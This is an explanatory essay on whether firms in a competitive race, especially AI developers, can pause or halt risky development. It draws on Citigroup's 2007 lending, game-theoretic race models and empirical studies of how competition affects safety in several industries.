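# Whether firms under competitive pressure can halt development of a risky technology

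## What would it mean for a firm to stop, and why might it be unable to?

Leaders of firms that develop a risky technology sometimes say they have no choice, because if their firm stopped, its rivals would carry on and the danger would be no smaller. If they are right, appeals to an executive's conscience achieve nothing, and only governments, or the rivals acting together, can slow the technology down. If they are wrong, they are choosing to continue and should have to defend that choice. A firm might also be able to stop for a limited time, with losses it can absorb. This debate is now mainly about artificial intelligence (AI), but a banker made a famous version of the leaders' argument in 2007.

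### Citigroup in the summer of 2007

In July 2007 Charles Prince, who ran the bank Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that his bank was still dancing. He denied that Citigroup was pulling back, but conceded that things would be "complicated" once the music stopped, meaning once money was harder to borrow. He later complained that the newspaper kept repeating the line about dancing without the concession.

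He was referring to leveraged lending, in this case loans to private equity firms, which buy whole companies largely with borrowed money. Those firms had pushed the banks into terms that heavily favored the borrower. At the end of June 2007, Citigroup had $69 billion committed to highly leveraged loans, according to its *Citi Expects Substantial Decline in Third Quarter Net Income* (2007).

Prince knew that the terms were bad. He later explained himself to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010). He thought no major bank could stop making such loans on its own. Nor could the banks agree to stop together, he said, because lawyers would have told him that he would go to jail for it (antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition). So at a dinner that the head of the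 Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised for Wall Street's chief executives that summer, he suggested that regulators direct all the banks to tighten their lending. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, attended, and his memoirs date the request to shortly before the newspaper interview.

Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) treats Prince's remark as a defence of recklessness. It then makes what seems the better point, that reckless firms beat careful ones where the market rewards risk.

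The market for these loans seized up within weeks. On 1 October Citigroup announced that it had written off about $1.4 billion on them and that its quarterly profit would fall by around 60 percent. On 4 November the bank reported in *Citi's Sub-Prime Related Exposure in Securities and Banking* (2007) that it had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. It estimated that the fall in their value would reduce its revenue by $8 billion to $11 billion. Prince resigned, calling this "the only honorable course", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citigroup CEO falls victim to loan crisis*. The next day the shares closed 36 percent below their level at the start of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uncertainty is a drag on Citigroup*.

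The losses that ended Prince's career came mostly from mortgage securities, not from the buyout lending he was describing when he talked about dancing. About $43 billion of the $55 billion was in the supposedly safest slices of bundled mortgage securities, and Prince told the Commission that he first heard of these holdings as a problem in his last weeks in the job. Only the buyout loans bear on whether a firm can stop, because there he saw the danger and felt unable to stop.

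His account calls for some caution, because he was defending his reputation, with lawyers beside him. Paulson's memoirs support his story about the dinner, but only his own word supports the claim that stopping was "impossible", and some of his other evidence casts doubt on it. He said that he had turned down a deal with the mortgage lender Ameriquest and had told his own consumer-lending staff not to make certain low-quality loans. So Citigroup could, at least sometimes, leave a profitable and risky business to others.

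### Different things a firm can stop doing

If Prince had decided to back away, he could have closed the lending desk for good, refused new loans until the terms improved, or just put off the next few deals. Journalists tend to call all of these a "pause", even though the firm gives up much more in some cases than in others.

| Action | Meaning | Main cost | How easily the firm can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
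| Halt | End work on a technology, with no planned date of return | All the future income from it, and the team | With difficulty: staff leave and their knowledge ages |
| Pause | Stop work already under way, intending to resume on a date or once a condition is met | Idle people and equipment, and ground lost to rivals | Easily after weeks, less so after a year |
| Delay | Start or release something later than planned while other work goes on | Time lost on one project | Very easily |
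| Refusal to release | Finish a product and keep it from customers | The sales; the development money has already gone | Easily: it takes a decision |
| Withdrawal from sale | Take away a product that customers already use | Sales, refunds and customers' trust | The product can return, but the customers may not |

A firm that delays one product by two months has given little evidence that it could halt development. A pause that the firm can easily reverse is easier to start, because it doesn't put the company's survival at risk. But it is also easier to abandon when competitive pressure builds, particularly if the firm itself decides whether the condition for resuming has been met.

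### What there is to stop in building an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The first stage of making one is pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. This is usually the most expensive stage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a late 2024 interview that it can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

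Pretraining produces a model that is knowledgeable but not very usable. In later training, people score the model's answers, or a program checks whether it has solved a problem, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make good results more likely. The company runs safety tests, and outside bodies often run their own.

Then the company can use the model internally before taking the last step, releasing it to customers. Its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same.

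A firm can intervene at any of these points. It can delay a pretraining run, or interrupt one and resume later from a saved copy of the weights, though it must keep paying for the chips. It can keep a finished model from its own staff, which slows its research but which customers would not notice. If it refuses to release a model, it gives up the sales, and thieves can still steal the weights and the model can still do harm from inside the firm. After release, the firm can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet on computers it controls, but it cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

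Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that when Anthropic slowed down in late 2026, it moved the start of a pretraining run from November to January, postponed the general release of some models and restricted internal use of another, while smaller research projects continued. In the terms above, the change to the pretraining run was a delay.

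### Stopping the work and stopping the danger

A firm has direct control only over its own work. Whether the technology stops as well depends on replacement, which is what happens when a rival supplies what the stopping firm gave up, so that the risk remains. The mortgage business had an example close to this. The insurer AIG, which had been covering banks against losses on bundled subprime mortgages, began to slow that business down. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, the securities firms simply started keeping a significant share of the risk themselves, and the production of these securities carried on. (They were AIG's customers more than its rivals, but the effect was much the same.)

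Whether replacement matters depends on who would suffer the harm. A bank that refuses to make bad loans saves itself the losses, even if every other bank goes on making them. Replacement matters when the harm is an externality, which falls on people other than the firm and its customers. Citigroup also put such people at risk. SIGTARP's official audit, *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), recounts that by November 2008 federal officials feared Citigroup's failure could do catastrophic damage to the economy, and agreed to give it $20 billion in capital as well as guarantees on its assets. A firm that stops to spare outsiders bears the whole loss itself, and if other firms fully replace it, the outsiders are no safer.

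Rivals may not fully replace a firm that stops, though, and they rarely do so instantly. They may be months behind, or lack the people and equipment to fill the gap. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American AI companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. He was arguing that his own six-week delay was substantial, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is. But even on his figures, if a leading company stopped, it could take others some time to reach the same point, and that time would be useful if somebody spent it making the technology safer.

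### Three meanings of "cannot"

An executive who says the firm cannot stop may mean that stopping would ruin it. One fairly direct test is to find firms that stopped and see whether they survived. For Citigroup the claim looks weak. Prince put its balance sheet at $2 trillion, about 29 times the $69 billion of loan commitments, and the bank had just reported the best six months in its 200-year history. Giving up buyout lending would have hurt, but it is hard to see how it would have made the bank fail. Halting would be a more serious threat to a company that makes only AI models, though delaying one model would be a much smaller step.

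Or the executive may mean that a leader who tried to stop would lose the job, or that the board would reverse the decision. Testing this requires looking at what happened to leaders who tried. Prince never did, so the board had no such decision to reverse. When he offered to resign over the mortgage losses, several directors spent days arguing that he should stay, which doesn't suggest that the board was eager to replace him. Oneindia's *Citi cuts 3rd-qtr profit, shrs fall as CEO quits* (2007) reports that the bank's largest individual shareholder, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, withdrew his support that week, once it was clear that a big write-down was coming. But the directors and Alwaleed were reacting to a loss, and we don't know how they would have reacted to a decision to forgo profits while the market was still booming.

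A third possibility is that the leader has the power to stop and the firm would survive it, but the leader thinks the sacrifice too great. Strictly, this leader is unwilling rather than unable to stop, and this seems to be the best description of Prince in 2007. The position isn't necessarily discreditable. If competitors would take over everything the firm gave up, and the harm would fall on outsiders, stopping alone achieves nothing, so almost any sacrifice is too great. Evidence that a leader is in this position would be a change of behaviour when stopping requires less sacrifice, for instance when a regulator binds every competitor at once. Prince asked for regulation of that kind, which a leader who simply wanted to keep going would have had little reason to do.

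### Where the pressure comes from

Some of the difficulty of stopping comes from inside the firm. The people who know most about a project are usually the people who built it, and their jobs and reputations depend on its going ahead. Prince said of his mortgage-securities managers that it is very hard for people to admit that something they did was a mistake, which is why a bank always gives a bad loan to somebody new to sort out. He thought that one manager, who was telling him the business would recover, could hardly have advised closing it, since that would have eliminated the manager's own job. A chief executive also needs a good deal of nerve to overrule the specialists. Prince thought that if he had ordered his traders, early in 2007, to sell securities with the highest possible credit rating, he would have "sounded like a lunatic".

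Investors can put pressure on a firm by selling their shares, voting against the directors or refusing to put in more money. Their expectations also matter, because managers of listed companies measure themselves against the earnings forecasts that analysts publish. Citigroup compared its results with its own forecast every day. An email on the results for 2 August 2007 showed the markets and banking business $162 million below that forecast, and Prince's chief operating officer compared the run of figures to water torture. A young company that spends more than it earns needs new money to keep operating, and investors may prefer a firm that hasn't stopped.

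When a firm stops, rivals can take its customers and hire its best staff, who may not want to miss the most interesting years of their field. If an early lead tends to grow, because the leader earns more and can spend more on the next version, a firm that pauses briefly may lose its position for good. It would lose only a few months' sales if leads are easy to win back. Economists and game theorists have built formal models of races to study which outcome to expect, and when a firm does better to continue even if every firm would prefer to slow down.

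## When does a race punish the firm that stops first?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a firm is bound to lose by stopping first, and when it loses only because the firms don't trust each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a simple model of a race, two firms, A and B, each decide once whether to build a technology or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. Building costs 1 unit. A firm that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. These numbers come from a simple arms race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In each cell of the table, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

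| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building, because it gets 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would do best to build and take the 10 units. The firms will stop only if something changes the payoffs, such as a heavy fine for building. Charles Prince sought this kind of change when he turned to the regulators in 2007.

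Now suppose that building also brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm 10 units, whichever firm caused it. A firm that builds alone pays 1 and then has an even chance of losing 10 or taking 10, for an average of −1. If both build, each pays 1 and has an even chance of losing 10, for an average of −6. A firm that holds back while the other builds loses 10 whether or not the disaster happens.

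| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B builds, A should still build, since −6 beats −10. But if B holds back, A should hold back too, since 0 beats −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone). Either both firms build or both hold back, and they both prefer to hold back. So both can stop without enforcement if each trusts the other to stop.

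A needs fairly strong trust in B, though. If A thinks B will build with probability q, A's expected loss is 10q if it holds back and 1 + 5q if it builds. A should therefore hold back only if q is below 20 percent, meaning A is more than 80 percent sure that B will hold back too. If the chance of disaster were 70 percent, A would need to be only about 29 percent sure.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five factors that favour cooperation between AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). One is about beliefs and the other four correspond to the cells of the table:

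- High trust: each firm is confident that the other will hold back.
- Shared upside: both do well if both hold back.
- Low exposure: a firm that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a firm that builds alone doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: both do badly if both build.

The punishment for stopping first is exposure, the loss a firm takes if it holds back alone. A modest change in exposure can make a large difference to how sure the firm must be of its rival. If A lost 7 units instead of 10 by holding back alone, it would need to be only 50 percent sure that B would hold back too.

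### When winning may kill the winner

Grace argues that if winning the AI race may kill the winner, the race is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they call it an arms race. On her numbers, once the chance of disaster passes 45 percent, building is no longer worthwhile for a firm whose rival holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Above 90 percent, a firm should hold back even if its rival builds, because there is almost nothing left to win.

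A forum essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more general version. If winning is worth W, a disaster would cause a loss of D, and the chance of disaster is p, a firm gains from building alone only when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p must be below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates a mutual stop may well be stable.

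The arithmetic is sound, but W and D have to be the values the decision-maker uses. One reader replied that an executive may see fast progress in AI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W enormous. D counts only what the firm itself would lose. When the harm falls on outsiders, the firm leaves most of it out, so p has to be very high before holding back makes sense. Grace's objection is therefore much weaker for risky technologies that mainly hurt outsiders than for those that could cause human extinction, which the firm's owners and managers couldn't escape.

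A stag hunt can also end badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because each expects that another firm would reach it anyway.

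Grace doubts that a firm should race even then. In one of her examples, the rival focuses entirely on speed, and a firm that focused entirely on safety would cut its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. An AI whose aims its makers had failed to control would have a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The firm still does best to put all its effort into safety, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI, and that is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe AI. Grace says her models are flawed in many ways, and this one depends on the rival using the safety work. But it describes a case in which a firm can do some good by slowing down alone.

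### How much safety a lead can buy

In these games, firms mostly choose only whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how careful they choose to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

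The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what the win is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s(1 − e). So it will challenge the leader if

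s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without provoking a challenge. It has every reason to go that far, because it wants its own AI to work. (If Δ/e is more than 1, it can take every precaution there is.)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. To beat a leader at 0.4, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. Leaving the leader alone is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by challenging.

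In this model, a leading firm loses its advantage only if it is more careful than its lead allows. A firm that is well ahead can slow down and still win, and it can slow down more if its rivals would not much mind its winning. If two firms are exactly level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, so the actual distance between AI companies matters a great deal.

In some models of competition between countries, the danger also comes from whoever is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states use a new technology before they have learned to limit its risks. They find that if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Highly adversarial competitors can't count on such restraint. In the two-country game of *Are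 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leader's strength may allow it to pause, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. Companies are probably less hostile to each other than great powers are, so the moderately adversarial case seems the better guide to them, at least while the prize is mostly money.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams are. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

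| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

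The race is safest in all four columns when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows somebody is close behind. But at the lower enmity, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why information can either raise or lower risk. When states learn about each other, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. In their model, public information is the less risky condition, except where a small lead almost settles the race.

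Recent work broadly confirms that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Two labs use 11 percent and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, three use 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk, and four use 95 percent, the model's maximum, and face an 81 percent risk. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the figure for three labs as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and surveys of AI researchers put the risk far lower. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds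 its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### When rivals can see each other stop

Each firm in these models chooses its course once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real firms watch each other and react, and two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow for this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

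In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until one halts for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using existing technology carries no risk. At some point the danger becomes so great that a firm would halt if it knew its rival would go no further. If firm A halts there, firm B sees this and halts too. A can predict this response, so it can safely halt first. As long as each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows the other is rational, they never go past that point in any equilibrium.

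If a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever halts and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

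A halt is the extreme form of slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can also slow partway, or pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A firm that slows from top speed to g reduces its speed by 1 − g. This lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows too, and by (1 − g)α if the rival keeps racing.

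The firms' choices depend on how the hazard of racing (the rate at which disaster strikes, averaged over the race) compares with these two costs. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the costs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a constant race is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

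Fudenberg and Koh also calculate how much a firm loses by slowing first in the middle range. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small head start over a relentless rival earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows, so slowing reduces its earnings by about 1.5 percent. They chose these values to illustrate the logic, so the percentage is not an estimate for any real company. The example does show that a firm can be right to race and still lose very little by slowing down.

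Secrecy makes slowing down harder to sustain. If rivals can observe only released models, a firm can race undetected until its next release and keep the lead it has built. In the middle range, joint restraint then survives only if this undetected period is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten it is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with nearly the same access as an employee.

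This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one final choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed while there is still time to respond. A firm could well be safer if it doesn't know exactly how close its rivals are but learns at once when they stop.

### What being first is worth

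Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with one finish line, where the first team across takes the whole prize. Gan's race also has a finish line, but the winner gets only half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning without guaranteeing it, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Under Gan's formula, a lab that finished a month behind two level rivals would see its chance of winning fall only from 33 to about 32 percent. If the first to arrive always won, the same delay would reduce that chance to zero.

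The same formula gives how much a lab loses from larger slowdowns. In this table, one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power it uses for capability research, and the other two respond in whatever way suits them best.

| The restrained lab's research share | Its chance of the prize | Risk of catastrophe if it acts alone | Risk if a rule binds all three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 75% | 75% |
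| 10% | about 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | about 15% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | about 1% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share that would be best for the three labs together. A lab that adopts it alone gives up almost all chance of the prize, and the benefit, which everyone shares, is 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, so replacement is incomplete.

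In Gan's model, how fast labs race depends heavily on how decisive it is to arrive early. When Gan makes early arrival half as decisive, racing labs cut their research from 50 to 8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent, without any agreement. When it is twice as decisive, they go as fast as the model allows. So a leader who says stopping is impossible is assuming that customers won't come back to a firm that was late.

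The finish line also matters because once a firm crosses it, nobody can reward restraint or retaliate against a firm that abandoned it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that have no finish line and keep earning as long as they avoid disaster, so the threat of a future race can keep both of them slow today.

Delaying is worthwhile only if the extra time makes the technology safer. If nobody learned anything about safety during a delay, the labs in Gan's model would be exposed to the danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate in both Fudenberg and Koh's second model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two equally matched players racing to AGI. A firm that used its pause for safety research might therefore do better than these models suggest.

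None of these models includes customers who pay for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, precautions only slow a team down, and Gan leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way. If buyers prefer a careful supplier, a firm that slows down can win some of them over, so it loses less by stopping first. But buyers will mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A hospital might well pay extra for an AI system that doesn't leak its patients' records. It has much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to cause a worldwide catastrophe, because nearly all the benefit would go to others.

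## Do competition and investor pressure measurably make firms less careful?

Economists have measured how firms' care changes with competition in several industries whose products can harm people. Rivals don't appear at random, so the researchers had to show that competition had changed firms' behavior and rule out that rivals had gathered where standards were already different.

### Where rivalry made firms less careful

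In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most drivers want a pass, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a regular customer can cost a garage thousands of dollars a year in repair work.

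On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. About seven cars in a hundred fail, so each extra rival led to passes for roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Several details suggest that competition was the cause. Stations that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also didn't affect the results of luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, which were easier to cheat on because a mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes and the rules let older cars take the test with more of their self-checks incomplete. But station owners choose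 where to open, so Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation.

They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles, only about 2 percent more than the nearly two million failures that did occur. The true effect is probably larger, since many drivers will travel farther than that for an easy test. Still, studies of the older tailpipe test suggested that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed, so a good deal of cheating evidently doesn't depend on having a competitor nearby.

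Car manufacturers may face a similar temptation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a modelling study that linked fiercer competition among car makers to more cheating on emissions. The study measured competition partly by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead.

The evidence from credit ratings is less settled. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share was one standard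 deviation (14 percentage points) higher, the two older agencies gave higher grades, equivalent to raising about one firm in five by one notch. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure fell to one in nine.

The grades also became less informative. Firms with a "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a better one when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think that agencies grade honestly to protect their reputation, which is worth less to them when competition will reduce their future profits. A bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so an overly generous rating can go unnoticed for a long time.

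But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relation with ratings after controlling for unobservable differences between industries. The evidence from government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did. The ratings evidence alone is therefore a weak basis for a conclusion.

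Scientists race each other too, and structural biology offers a rare chance to measure how this affects their work. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, where each structure has objective quality scores. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used facts known in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures near the top of this ranking were about 60 percent more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the high-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average low-ranked structure was better than about three quarters of the high-ranked ones.

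Important proteins may be harder to work on, but controlling for the protein's size and complexity made little difference to the link between promise and poor quality. The link was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose task was to map many proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. In a separate survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and run fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive. The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. Among projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrinks to about 0.5 standard deviations but remains clear, while the difference in speed is no longer statistically significant.

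### Where rivalry did no harm, or helped

The United States ended most economic regulation of its airlines in 1978, which exposed them to new competitors and price competition. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that the accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, although many people had expected airlines to cut spending on safety. The rate was already falling before deregulation, so the drop can't be credited to competition, but competition doesn't seem to have interrupted the improvement. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which should have become more common if airlines were skimping on maintenance, fell by 71 percent between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s.

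The new airlines had a worse safety record. Between 1979 and 1986, their passengers' risk of death was one in 870,000 flights, compared with one in 11.8 million on the established airlines. However, only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, so this comparison rests on very few events.

Profits seem to have mattered more than deregulation. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin rose by five percentage points, say from 5 to 10 percent, could expect about 5 percent fewer accidents the following year, and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and mid-sized airlines and may not have existed for the largest. Fatal accidents are so rare (an airline in the sample had one about every six years) that these estimates are imprecise. Rose also warns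 that they aren't evidence for or against deregulation, because its effect on safety would depend on how it changed profits. But they suggest that competition could make a firm less careful by leaving it short of money, even if its customers care a great deal about safety.

Some hospital studies found that patients were more likely to survive where hospitals faced more competition. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly American heart-attack patients. They measured competition by using distance to predict which hospitals patients would choose, because a good hospital attracts patients and can make its area look less competitive than it is. In 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas. The results for the 1980s were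 less clear, which suggests that the benefit depended on how insurers paid for care.

Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen found a cleverer way around the same problem in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). English governments avoid closing public hospitals in places where they expect a close election, so these places have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how good the hospitals are. One additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after heart attacks. The method works only if close elections don't help hospitals in some other way, such as by bringing them extra money.

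An earlier English reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who could see waiting times but had no published death rates to compare. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died.

### What customers see and what they reward

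A common explanation for these differences is that competition protects safety when buyers can observe it, and weakens it when the harm is hidden or falls on someone other than the buyer. The table lists the cases.

| Setting | What wins customers or credit | Who bears the harm | Result of more rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | More lenient tests |
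| Credit ratings | A high grade | Investors | Higher, less informative grades (disputed) |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Scientists who use the structure | Lower quality, probably faster work |
| US airlines after 1978 | Low fares, good service and a safe reputation | Passengers | Accidents kept falling |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Short waits and low prices | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
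| English hospitals in the later study | A reputation for good care | Patients | Better management and survival |

The explanation fits the evidence fairly well. The two sets of English results are the most useful comparison because they cover the same industry and type of harm, but other things changed between the two periods, including how the government set prices.

Competition can reduce care even when buyers can see the quality of the work. In protein research, any scientist can look up the quality scores, yet the most competitive projects still had the worst ones, and scientists gave most of the credit to whoever published first. Buyers also have to choose the careful firm over the fast or cheap one. Drivers in New York could often tell which garages inspected cars leniently, and took their cars there for that reason.

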